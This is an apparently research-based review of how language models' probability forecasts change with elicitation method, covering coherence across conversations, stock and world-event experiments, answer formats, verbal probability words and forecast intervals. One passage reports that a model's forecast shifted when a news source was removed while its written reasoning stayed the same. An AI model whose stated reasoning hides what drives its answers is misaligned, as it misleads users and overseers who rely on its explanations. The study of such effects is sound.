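Paleka and colleagues asked the models each question in a new conversation, a method called *separate elicitation*. This resembles ordinary use, where different people ask related questions without seeing each other's answers. In *joint elicitation*, one conversation contains several related questions, so the model can take its other answers into account. Models contradict themselves much less this way, but that alone doesn't make their forecasts more accurate.

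### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar tested both methods on stock returns. They picked 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day, for a total of 100 stock-days. The model saw the stock's last 60 daily returns, usually without its name, and forecast the next day's return. Andrews and Sarkar measured returns in units of each stock's standard deviation and divided them into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more.

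An event can include or leave out each range, so four ranges make 2⁴ = 16 possible events. One includes no range and can't happen, and another includes all four and must happen. The other 14 became the questions, such as "the return is negative" and "the return is within one standard deviation of zero". A coherent forecaster needs only three probabilities to answer all 14, because each event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its ranges, and those of all four ranges add up to 100%.

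In one especially incoherent set of answers, a model gave 40.00% to a return between −1 and 0, 38.33% to a return between 0 and 1, and 81.67% to a return between −1 and 1. The first two add up to only 78.33%. At prices set by these probabilities, a bettor can buy a third of a one-dollar ticket on each narrow range for a total of 26.11 cents and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range for 27.22 cents. The wide ticket pays exactly when one of the narrow tickets does, so the payouts cancel and the bettor keeps 1.11 cents whatever happens.

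Andrews and Sarkar limit the bettor to tickets with a total face value of one dollar, counting both purchases and sales. They measure incoherence as the largest profit the bettor can guarantee within that limit, which is 0.0111 here. This is also how far the answers are from being coherent, since raising the probabilities of both narrow ranges by 1.11 percentage points and lowering that of the wide one by 1.11 points would remove the contradiction, and no smaller adjustment would.

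This profit is on a different scale from the logarithmic measure that Paleka and colleagues used, although both are in dollars. The table compares the two for a claim and its opposite.

| Claim | Opposite | Profit per dollar of stake | Logarithmic measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.4% | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 89% | 1% | 0.050 | 0.057 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.200 | 0.174 |

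For probabilities near 50%, Paleka and colleagues' failure threshold of 0.01 corresponds to about 0.05 on the new measure. The new measure gives the second and third rows the same score, so it penalizes contradictions about very unlikely events less than theirs does.

When Andrews and Sarkar asked the questions separately, the average profit for GPT-OSS-120B was 0.0021, about as bad as the first row. The profit reached 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and 0.01 on only six. Rounding could explain at most 0.00005, since the model answered to four decimal places. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of 15 models, which included recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.199, about as bad as giving 70% to both a claim and its opposite.

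The Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216 (lower is better). The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although some of them may have seen the actual returns in training. The scores are probably close together because the next day's return is very hard to predict, which leaves little room for a good forecaster to do better than the rest. If returns followed a normal curve, a forecaster who took every probability from that curve and ignored the recent returns would expect a score of about 0.205.

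### Grouping the questions

Andrews and Sarkar ran their format experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B. They chose it partly because early trials suggested it was unusually coherent, so a less coherent model might react differently. The table shows how each change affected the guaranteed profit.

| Change from the standard prompt | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| All 14 events in one prompt | Almost zero |
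| Each event alongside its opposite | Lower |
| Pairs of loosely related events | Higher |
| Average of up to five runs | Slightly lower |
| Number of past returns in each range added | Lower |
| Instructions to count the past returns, then use judgement | Much higher |
| Company's name added | Slightly higher |
| Company's name and a news headline added | Much higher |

When the prompt listed all 14 events, the remaining contradictions were about the size of rounding errors. GPT-OSS-120B reasons before it answers, so it could assign a probability to each of the four ranges and then add them up. Nothing prompts a model to start from the ranges when it gets one question at a time.

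The loosely related pairs show that asking two questions in the same prompt isn't enough to make forecasts consistent. The events in these pairs either overlapped without one containing the other or could not both happen. For example, a prompt might ask about a negative return and a return within one standard deviation of zero. The two answers constrain each other only weakly, while the answers that must match exactly are in other conversations. Each event is also paired with a different event each time, which may shift the model's answer in different directions.

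Averaging repeated runs lowered the profit only a little, because the model nearly always gave exactly the same answers. Most of its contradictions would therefore remain no matter how many times someone asked the questions.

Questions that are more closely related expose more contradictions. Andrews and Sarkar showed this with sets of eight questions about two stocks, A and B. Four questions in each set asked for the probability that A's return would fall in a given range. In the "linked" sets, the other four split one of those events into cases according to B's return, so the probabilities of the cases had to add up to the probability of the event. In the "dispersed" sets, the four cases came from four different events, so their probabilities had no such constraint. The linked sets produced 0.00097 more profit, and a similar test with two days instead of two stocks produced 0.0021 more.

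Some effects of the prompt have no obvious explanation. The model's forecasts for the first day were significantly more coherent when the prompt's introduction asked it to think about the next three days than when the introduction mentioned two days. Showing the model a second stock's returns also made its answers about the first stock less coherent.

### Headlines, moods and stray numbers

Counting the returns for the model helped, while telling the model to count them hurt, possibly because supplied counts give every conversation the same starting point. A model that does its own counting has to work through 60 numbers again for each question, and a mistake in one conversation won't be repeated in the next. The instructions also told it to adjust the result using its judgement, and it could adjust differently each time. Andrews and Sarkar don't test these explanations.

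A headline may create contradictions in a similar way. When a model is asked about each outcome separately, news of a lawsuit could raise the probability it gives to a large fall without lowering the probability it gives to a small rise. The headline may well be useful information, so the more contradictory forecasts are not necessarily less accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar also added notes from an imaginary user that should not affect the forecast. At least six of the seven notes made the answers significantly less coherent:

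- a guess that "my gut says the probability is around 70%";
- optimism ("I'm feeling really optimistic about this");
- fear of what the stock might do;
- a phone battery at 70%;
- a cup of coffee that morning;
- an investment of about 10% of the user's savings in the company.

The first two had the largest effects, and the worst case raised the profit about tenfold. A small shift towards 70% would be enough to cause that increase. Suppose a model would otherwise give the four ranges 15%, 35%, 35% and 15%. If it moves each answer a twentieth of the way to 70%, the answers become 17.75%, 36.75%, 36.75% and 17.75%, which add up to 109%. A bettor who sells a quarter of a ticket on each range then makes a guaranteed profit of just over 0.02, about ten times GPT-OSS-120B's usual average.

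The two largest effects are the hardest to interpret. "The probability" in the gut-feeling note means the probability of whichever event that conversation is about, so the same user gives a 70% chance that the stock will fall in one conversation and a 70% chance that it won't in another. A model that gave a little weight to the user's opinion would contradict itself across conversations, but only because the opinions conflicted. The same applies to "optimistic about this" if the model takes "this" to mean the event in the question. Andrews and Sarkar accept that some notes could carry information, but say that most of them should still lead to coherent answers. The notes about the coffee and the phone battery are better evidence of a real weakness because they have nothing to do with the stock.

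The wording of a question can also change forecasts from systems that do research before answering. *FinForesight* (2026) tested two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each in two research systems, on financial questions about China, the United States and Hong Kong. Rewording a question without changing its meaning materially changed 17% to 24% of the predictions. Small changes to the numbers, such as different units or fewer decimal places, changed 7% to 9%. Some of these changes may be random variation. The average score hardly moved, which would happen if the changes helped about as often as they hurt. A benchmark's average can therefore be stable even when the forecast a user gets depends on how they phrased the question.

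Because the profit measure doesn't depend on the actual outcome, Andrews and Sarkar could also apply it to forecasts about the distant future. They asked about the stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years later, assuming the company was still listed.

| Day of the return | Average profit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Next trading day | 0.0021 | 0.0015 to 0.0027 |
| 2 years later | 0.0080 | 0.0064 to 0.0099 |
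| 5 years later | 0.0070 | 0.0056 to 0.0088 |
| 10 years later | 0.0077 | 0.0060 to 0.0096 |

The profit was three to four times as high for the distant days, but it didn't grow between two years and ten. If distance alone made the model incoherent, ten years should be worse than two. The long-range prompts also contained several extra sentences, including the condition about the company's survival. Since a remark about coffee can make the answers less coherent, the extra text may have caused much of the increase. A fair comparison would use equally long prompts for the next day.

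### World events

*From Prompts to Posteriors*, by Filbry, Melo and Gal at the University of Oxford, tested models on questions about politics and business, which are closer to the forecasts people usually want. The researchers built 30 scenarios from ForecastBench, a regularly updated benchmark of forecasting questions. Ten scenarios asked about an event and its opposite, ten used two wordings of one question, and ten asked about six thresholds, such as whether Nvidia's share price would close below $150, $140 and so on down to $100. Each model answered the questions in separate conversations, and then one after another in a single conversation. The table shows some contradictions between answers from separate conversations.

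| Model | First question | Answer | Second question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026 | 35% | China does not | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nvidia closes below $150 in 2026 | 80% | Nvidia closes below $140 in 2026 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At least 1,000 deaths in an India–Pakistan conflict before 2027 | 3% | Death toll reaches four figures | 10% |
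| Gemma 4 31B | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026 | 70% | Russia controls at least 75% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Courts block restrictions on postal ballots before the 2028 election | 70% | Courts strike them down | 60% |

When the questions were asked in separate conversations, more than half of the scenarios contained a contradiction for nearly every combination of model and rule. When they were asked in one conversation, the number fell to three of 30 scenarios for Gemini and one for Gemma. It also fell markedly for Qwen, an older model that doesn't reason before answering. Thirty scenarios are too few to rank Gemini and Gemma, but the drop from over half to three or one is much too large to be due to chance.

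The rates for separate conversations need careful interpretation because Filbry and colleagues count any deviation as a failure. Probabilities for an event and its opposite that add up to 101% count the same as the Taiwan answers, which add up to 123%. Random variation would also produce some contradictions. If a model's typical answers to the six threshold questions were spaced five percentage points apart, and each answer varied between runs with a standard deviation of three points, at least one neighbouring pair would be in the wrong order about half the time.

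Some of the "equivalent" questions are not equivalent. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers in the last row make sense. But Gemini made an error on the same pair. It gave 35% to "strike down" and only 30% to "block", even though a court that strikes down a rule also blocks it.

### What do two conversations have in common?

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation that they share across conversations. The first claim is well supported. A model that can see it gave an event a 35% chance nearly always gives the opposite outcome 65%, so the contradictions between conversations can't come from an inability to calculate the opposite probability.

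Separate conversations still share the same trained model, and its habits can produce very regular answers. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave models a few points from an unknown curve and asked them to predict its height at other places. Even when the models predicted each place in a separate conversation, the predictions formed smooth curves. GPT-OSS-120B's answers about stocks were also nearly coherent, although it never saw its earlier answers.

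Both of those tasks give the model numbers to work from. A model given the same 60 returns can work out nearly the same probabilities every time. The Taiwan question supplied no evidence, so in each conversation the model had to base its number on whatever the wording led it to recall. It may draw on reports of military exercises when asked "Will China blockade Taiwan?" and on how rarely such things happen when asked "Will China *not* blockade Taiwan?"

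Separate answers would then agree to the extent that each conversation leads the model to the same starting point. The effect of adding ready-made counts in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment fits this explanation. Researchers could test the explanation with questions about world events by adding the same short summary of evidence, including a base rate, before both a question and its opposite. The contradictions should shrink if a missing starting point causes them, even though neither conversation contains the other's answer.

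Such a test would also have to measure random variation. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) describes a system that searches news articles and takes the median of five forecasts from a small Qwen model. Its forecasts differed by six percentage points on average between two runs on the same questions. Averaging Gemini's answers on Taiwan over many runs would show whether they typically add up to 123% or did so by chance.

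### Better, or only tidier?

Neither forecasting study compares the accuracy of joint and separate answers. The comparison would reveal little for the stock forecasts, because GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions averaged about 0.2 percentage points, and removing errors that small can hardly change a Brier score.

For the world events, the joint answers may not have been much better than the separate ones. Filbry and colleagues asked the questions one after another, so the first question in a joint conversation had the same prompt as the separate version. Joint elicitation therefore could not improve the first answer. It could only help the model fit later answers to that one.

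For example, suppose Gemini is asked about a Taiwan blockade first, repeats its original 35%, and then gives 65% for no blockade. If it is asked about no blockade first and repeats its original 88%, it then gives 12% for a blockade. Each conversation is coherent, but the chance of a blockade depends on which question came first. The table compares these answers with the original pair and with the nearest coherent pair, which lowers both original answers by 11.5 points. The scores are averages over the two questions.

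| Answers | Blockade | No blockade | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations | 35% | 88% | 0.598 | 0.068 |
| Nearest coherent pair | 23.5% | 76.5% | 0.585 | 0.055 |
| Together, blockade first | 35% | 65% | 0.423 | 0.123 |
| Together, opposite first | 12% | 88% | 0.774 | 0.014 |

The nearest coherent pair scores slightly better than the separate answers whatever the outcome, because it uses both of them. Asking the questions together doesn't guarantee an improvement, because each joint conversation keeps the first answer and doesn't use the one the model would have given to the second question alone. If the first answer is the worse of the two, the joint forecast is worse than the contradictory separate answers.

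Listing all the questions before the model answers, as Andrews and Sarkar did with the 14 events, avoids part of this problem because the model can consider the whole set before it gives any forecast. This could make the forecasts more accurate as well as consistent, since thinking about the opposite of an event may bring up reasons the model would otherwise miss. Nobody seems to have tested this with forecasts of world events.

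In their curve-fitting experiments, Lei and Cooper compared the quality of joint and separate answers. They gave six models two points on a curve, told them the general type of curve, and sampled 50 sets of predictions for each format. When a model wrote all its predictions in a single answer, the predictions were more consistent with each other but less faithful to the two known points, and they fitted the stated type of curve less often. Lei and Cooper attribute the poorer fit to errors that build up, since each new prediction depends on the ones before it.

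Joint answers also reflected uncertainty less well. Many curves can fit two points, and Lei and Cooper sometimes warned the models about this. When the questions were asked separately, the warning made predictions vary more where the true curve was harder to determine, as they should. The warning had much less effect in the joint format, although the models seemed to interpret it correctly in both.

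A list of fixed-year questions has a similar structure because its answers are points on a curve that rises over time. A model that gives probabilities for 2030, 2040 and 2050 together might produce a smooth curve that fits the known facts worse than three separate answers would. This is only an analogy, though, and Lei and Cooper didn't let the models reason before answering, a step that might prevent errors from building up.

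Another way to get consistent answers is to rewrite every question in one standard form before the model sees it. A system could turn "Will China not blockade Taiwan?" into "Will China blockade Taiwan?" and subtract the answer from 100%. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* reports that standardising how prompts describe probabilities made models' advice much more consistent. Switching between gains and losses changed the advice in 34% of comparisons without the standard form but only 6.7% with it, about the same rate as repeating an identical prompt. Greater consistency did not necessarily mean better decisions. With Gemini's answers, this method would always give 35% for a blockade, and the 88% would never appear.

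For the same reason, a single conversation is not enough to test whether the two timing formats agree. In the earlier example, a model gives 2042 as the median year in one conversation and a 38% chance by 2042 in another. If both questions are asked in one conversation, the model may give 2042 and then 50%, or 38% and then a median of about 2052. Either conversation would pass a coherence check, even though the medians are about ten years apart. Researchers can detect the inconsistency by asking the questions in both orders, in separate conversations, and comparing only the first answers.

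## Does the form of the answer change the forecast?

In most of the experiments so far, the model had to give a single number. *From Prompts to Posteriors*, for example, required "exactly one decimal number between 0 and 1". But a model can express the same forecast as several candidate probabilities, a word such as "unlikely" or a range of values, and researchers can also read a probability from the model's internal activity. Changing the form often changes the answer, and the same change can improve one model's answers and worsen another's. Many of the experiments showing this use everyday judgements or arithmetic problems, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts.

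### One number or five candidates

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, compared two answer formats. In one, the model gives a single probability for a statement. In the other, it lists five possible probabilities for the statement and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the weighted average counts as its answer.

A follow-up study, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), includes an example from OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol. The model read about Tomasz, a keen hiker who notes down every bird he sees, and estimated the chance that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. It answered 2% when asked for one number. When asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is 1.925%, so the format made almost no difference in this example.

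The form of the answer made more difference in *Hearsay or Fact?*, which used 240 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair described a situation, and the other made a claim about it. The models gave the probability of the claim before and after being given one more fact, which made the claim either more or less likely. For instance, wet ground and umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should weaken that conclusion. Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings. Two small models running on a local computer were tested on all 240 pairs, and the other 13 configurations on 120.

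In the table, extreme answers are at most 5% or at least 95%. The response to evidence is how far the new fact moved the answer in the right direction, on average, in percentage points.

| Model | Extreme answers, one number | Extreme answers, five candidates | Response to evidence, one number | Change with five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | −13.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | −7.9 |
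| GPT-6.1-sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | −2.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.4% | 4.2% | 17.6 | −2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 38.8% | 22.5% | 26.6 | −2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 32.3% | 23.3% | 28.3 | −3.7 |

Listing candidates made extreme answers rarer in all 15 configurations. It also weakened the response to evidence in every configuration except Claude Sonnet 5.5, where the small increase could be due to chance. The table leaves out the other eight configurations, whose changes fell within the same range of −13.7 to +0.5 points.

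Averaging explains part of this. Suppose a model would answer 97% if asked for a single number, but is asked for a range of values and lists 85%, 90%, 95%, 97% and 99% with equal weights. The average is 93.2%, because values can fall much further below 97% than above it. If the model's answer before the new fact was 50% in both formats, the fact moves its forecast by about 43 points instead of 47.

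Jhang checked this by taking the candidate with the highest weight instead of the average. For GPT-OSS-120B, the 2.3-point loss disappeared, and the response became slightly stronger than with a single number. For OLMo-2-7B, the loss was 14.5 points, no better than with the average, so its candidates must have followed the evidence poorly. Jhang planned this analysis only after seeing the main results, so it is more tentative.

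A weaker response isn't necessarily worse, because the dataset records whether each fact should raise or lower the probability but not by how much, so only the direction of a change can be judged right or wrong. With five candidates, Qwen3-8B moved the wrong way after 34% of the facts that should have raised its answer, up from 14%. But across all the facts, the share of correct moves stayed at 66%. The format mainly affected cases in which the single number had not moved, turning them into a mixture of correct and incorrect moves.

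These are also inferences about ordinary scenes, not predictions of future events. In forecasting, a format that produces fewer extreme answers would worsen the excessive caution that Alur and colleagues found, but it could help an overconfident model.

### Problems with a correct answer

The idea that asking for several candidate answers might improve calibration comes from research on factual questions, which Jhang summarises. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4 was better calibrated on two sets of questions when it gave four guesses instead of one, but worse calibrated on a third. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues found that models mostly stated a confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and that asking for several guesses with a probability for each improved calibration.

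In those studies the candidates were rival answers, such as "Sydney" and "Canberra" for the capital of Australia. Writing down a second answer may make a model less confident in the first. Jhang's candidates are rival probabilities for one claim, and listing 60%, 65% and 70% adds no new reason for doubt, so the earlier gains may not carry over.

Jhang's follow-up study tested the format on problems with exact answers. In one type of problem, a condition affects 1% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, nine of the ten with the condition test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 without it. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 9 in 108 chance, or 8.3%, of having the condition.

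When the prompt set out such figures clearly, models that gave a single number were almost always right, so other formats could be only slightly more accurate. Jhang therefore ran a small pilot with the figures embedded in a story. The table shows the average error in percentage points for two models.

| Answer form | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 10.9 | 29.9 |
| Five weighted candidates | 19.3 | 18.3 |
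| One number, then five candidates in ascending order | 7.3 | 14.8 |

The plain five-candidate format nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's error and cut Qwen3-8B's by more than a third. Having the model write a single answer first helped both. Each figure comes from only four problems, so the sizes of these effects are unreliable.

In a later experiment, registered in advance, Jhang isolated the effect of asking for weights. One prompt asked for candidates with weights and the other for candidates alone. Asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 points on the story problems. Using or ignoring the weights in the same set of answers changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the models must have written different candidates when asked for weights. A researcher who only tries different ways of averaging the answers would miss this.

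Asking for weights also made the models less consistent. In some problems, the model had to work out the overall success rate for two groups with different rates. Jhang described the same groups once by how often they succeeded and once by how often they failed, and asked for the overall success rate both times. The gap between the two answers grew by 3.88 points when the prompt asked for weights.

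Other results in the follow-up also differ between models. In one test, Jhang told the models that something had happened and then asked for its probability, so the right answer was 100%. Listing candidates moved GPT-OSS-120B's answers about 10.7 points further from 100% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's about 4.2 points closer.

In another test, the models estimated a quantity after seeing an irrelevant number from a random-number generator. Jhang scored the number's influence from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the estimate moved in full proportion to the number). The five-candidate format lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised GPT-OSS-120B's from 0.04 to 0.20, so the format's effect may depend on the model.

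### Percentages, smaller scales and odds

Jhang asked for probabilities on scales from 0 to 7, 13, 15 or 23 as well as from 0 to 100. Answers on all of these scales convert to percentages by multiplication, so 3.5 on the scale from 0 to 7 means 50%.

Models sometimes answer with a percentage from the question, such as the medical test's 90% detection rate, which is one reason to use an unfamiliar scale. In a second preregistered experiment, smaller scales made such matches much rarer but increased the average error. Jhang points out that the drop in matches doesn't prove the models copied less, since a percentage from the question may be harder to express on the new scale.

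Asking for several different candidates can also add error when the scale is coarse. In the pilot, GPT-4o-mini had to answer some problems in whole numbers from 0 to 7. Its average error was 6.1 points when it gave one number and 14.1 points when it gave five different candidates. If the best answer is 0, the model still has to list four other numbers, and the unweighted average of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2 out of 7, or 29%. The model can avoid this error only by giving the extra candidates almost no weight.

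Jhang also presented some medical problems in percentages and others as counts out of 10,000 people. People usually do better with counts. The models were already close to perfect with percentages, so this test couldn't show whether counts help them too.

Asking for odds changes the format more than any of these scales does. College graduates gave a far lower estimate of extinction risk when they answered in the form "1 in X". On Jhang's scales, the difference between 1% and 0.01% is a small step near the bottom. In the "1 in X" form, the same difference is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, which is as noticeable as the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1. A model might handle Jhang's scales well and still change its forecast when asked for odds.

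Researchers could test this by asking a model for a percentage and for a "1 in X" answer in separate conversations, each with and without the examples of rare events that the graduates read.

They would need to choose the measure of disagreement carefully. If a model gave the graduates' two answers, 5% and 1 in 15 million, the guaranteed profit V that Paleka and colleagues use would be only 0.051. Answers of 50% and 72% give about the same V, although they differ by a factor of 1.44 and the graduates' answers differ by a factor of 750,000. For rare events, the ratio between the two answers would be more informative.

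### Reading a forecast from inside the model

When a model writes "20%", it usually had some chance of writing "30%" or "60%" instead. Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, average all these possible answers, weighting each by the model's probability of writing it. They use the standard deviation as a measure of uncertainty.

For example, suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering "20%", a 30% chance of answering "30%" and a 20% chance of answering "60%". The forecast is 0.5 × 20% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 31%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The most likely answer alone would give 20%. This method resembles the five-candidate format, but it takes the weights from the model's token probabilities instead of asking the model to write them.

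Soru and Marshall had their system invent 150 possible events on 15 topics in February 2024 and checked in October which had happened. On the 72 events in the test set, the system had a Brier score of 0.186 (lower is better), against 0.236 for plain GPT-4o and 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Besides using token probabilities, the system collected recent news and trends and recalibrated its forecasts using the other events. Soru and Marshall don't separate the effects of these changes, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the token probabilities.

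Researchers can also train a *probe*, a small model that predicts something from the activity inside a larger one. Probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting, were substantially better calibrated than the model's own forecasts, and the result was the same for two larger models. This could mean that the model's internal activity contains a better forecast than its answers do, but a probe trained on questions with known outcomes could also learn to correct the model's usual errors, as a calibration formula does.

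Other tests on the same model give stronger evidence that its written answers leave out some of what influences its forecasts. When the researchers removed an influential news source from the prompt, the forecast often changed while the written reasoning stayed the same. The probes predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. The researchers could also usually recover the model's final answer and confidence before it had written any reasoning.

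If that holds for other models, requiring an explanation may affect forecasts less than expected. It would then matter less that Zambrano Chaves and colleagues required reasoning for survival curves but not for median survival times. But the model in the probe tests is small and specially trained, and a larger model's forecasts may depend more on its reasoning.

A single number also doesn't show how firm the forecast is. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) turn a model's written probability into a distribution over possible probabilities. Two of the distributions they discuss have a mean of 60%, but standard deviations of 20 points and about 7 points. They are hard to tell apart from outcomes alone, because the event should happen 60% of the time in both cases.

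Dai and colleagues trained their calibrator on human forecasts as well as outcomes. It learned how widely forecasters disagreed on Metaculus questions and how much the price had moved on Polymarket questions. On 1,614 later questions, the spread of the calibrator's distributions predicted errors better than the forecasting model's stated confidence.

The calibrator is a separate small model whose only inputs are the question and the first model's number. Its spread therefore reflects which kinds of question people disagree on, and it could be the same for two models that gave 60% for very different reasons.

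### Numbers and words

People often ask a model whether something is likely and get a word such as "unlikely" in reply. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested how 19 models interpret 11 such expressions. They asked each model ten times to place each expression on a scale from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

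On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people do and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which the models placed at about 51% and people at about 37%. People disagree about this word, and tend to use it for a probability close to either zero or 50%.

The models also gave most of the other words higher values than people do. The table shows the sum of the average values for each pair of opposites.

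| Pair | Sum for models | Sum for people |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible + certain | 99.9% | 98% |
| Very unlikely + very likely | 95.7% | 93% |
| Improbable + probable | 91.3% | 84% |
| Unlikely + likely | 95.7% | 85% |

If the two words in a pair were exact opposites, their probabilities would add up to 100%. The models come closer to this than people do. For "unlikely" and "likely", the models' sum is about 11 points higher than people's, an average of roughly five points per word.

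A reader who sees "unlikely" will probably imagine a lower chance than the model would attach to that word. The reader would then be too reassured by "side effects are unlikely" and made too pessimistic by "recovery is unlikely". The mismatch may be worse for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones such as "likely", but the evidence is weak. The difference averaged 2.1 points (p = 0.05) and was not significant when the models had to explain their answers. The human figures are also decades old, and people may now use some of the words differently.

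Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models translate consistently between numbers and words. They gave a model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a new query what number the word meant. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25, and four small models had larger errors than that.

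Some of this error is unavoidable because models use few distinct values. If a model returns only ten different numbers, its average error can't be below 2.5 points, even if it spaces them perfectly. Most of the measured errors are well above this minimum, so the models are also inconsistent in how they use the words. A five-point error may not matter for a forecast near 50%, but for a risk of 1% it would be five times the risk.

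Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers more stable, with some exceptions. GPT-5.4-nano once reversed the scale and put "impossible" at 90%. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes estimated how often someone would type the exact phrase "almost certain" instead of interpreting it.

These tests cover the meaning of isolated words. When a model forecasts a real event, it may choose a word differently from how it chooses a number. Researchers could ask for a word in one conversation and a percentage in another, then have the same model translate the word into a number. The two forms would disagree only if the translated number differed from the percentage by more than the model's usual error when converting a number to a word and back.

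### Intervals and thresholds

The two timing questions have equivalents for any quantity. A threshold question fixes a value, and the forecaster gives a probability, such as the chance that Nvidia's share price will close below $120. A request for a 90% interval fixes the probability, and the forecaster gives two values, usually the 5% and 95% quantiles. Each is like the date given in answer to a fixed-probability timing question, but it is an amount.

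Suppose a model forecasts with 90% confidence that an airport will handle between 40 and 50 million passengers next year. In another conversation, it gives an 18% chance of more than 50 million. These answers conflict because the first leaves only a 10% chance for totals below 40 million and above 50 million combined.

If the interval leaves 5% at each end, the conflict is between 5% and 18%, which gives a V of 0.046. Even on the most generous reading, with the full 10% at one end, the conflict is between 10% and 18%, and V is 0.014, still above the failure threshold of 0.01. This test doesn't assume any shape for the curve. The conflict alone doesn't show whether the interval is too narrow or the threshold answer is too high, but results on the accuracy of models' intervals suggest that a narrow interval is the more likely explanation.

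In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions from news articles, such as how large the silver supply deficit would be in 2025. The models could search a fixed collection of older articles before answering. A well-calibrated model's intervals would contain the true value about 90% of the time.

| Model | Share of 90% intervals containing the true value |
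|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

None of the 11 models reached the 90% target. If forecast errors followed a normal curve around the middle of each interval, Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals would have to be about 1.3 times as wide to reach it, and DeepSeek v3.2's about 1.9 times. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and several companies have since released stronger models.

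Models may do worse on uncertain questions than these figures suggest. Qin and Andriushchenko tried to remove questions that a model could answer by looking up a fact, but one of their published examples asks how much climate finance developed countries have agreed to provide each year by 2035. Governments had settled on $300 billion in November 2024, before the article collection began. A model can safely give a very narrow interval for a question like that, which raises the average.

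Qin and Andriushchenko also asked for 80% and 95% intervals, giving the models background information but no search tool. The models gave wider intervals when asked for higher confidence, but the intervals contained the true value less often than they should have at all three levels.

The models' intervals were least reliable for large quantities. Most models' intervals contained the true value more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's rate from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1 did best at medium reasoning effort.

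A model could make 100% of its intervals contain the true value by making them enormous, so Qin and Andriushchenko also use a score that adds the interval's width to a penalty for missing the true value. Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the true value and the nearer end. If the airport in the example handles 52 million passengers, the interval from 40 to 50 million scores 10 + 20 × 2 = 50, while an interval from 35 to 55 million scores 20. The benchmark applies the formula to logarithms so that questions with answers in the millions don't outweigh questions with single-digit answers.

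Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly by this score because its intervals were fairly wide and still often missed the true value, so widening them all by the same amount wouldn't fully fix this. All the models gave wider intervals on questions where their estimates were further off, so the width carries some information about uncertainty.

If models, like people, are better calibrated when they judge a given value than when they give a range, their answers to the two kinds of question will conflict. We can estimate the size of the conflict from GPT-5.4's intervals, which missed about 25% of the time. If the misses were split equally between the two ends, a well-calibrated estimate of the chance of a value above the upper end would be about 12%, while the interval implies 5%.

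QuantSightBench scores only the intervals, but a small addition would test whether the form of the answer changes the forecast. After a model gives an interval, the researcher could ask it in a new conversation for the chance that the quantity exceeds the upper end. The answer should be about 5%. An answer of 12% would mean the model judges uncertainty more realistically when the question names the value, while 5% would mean it is overconfident in both forms.

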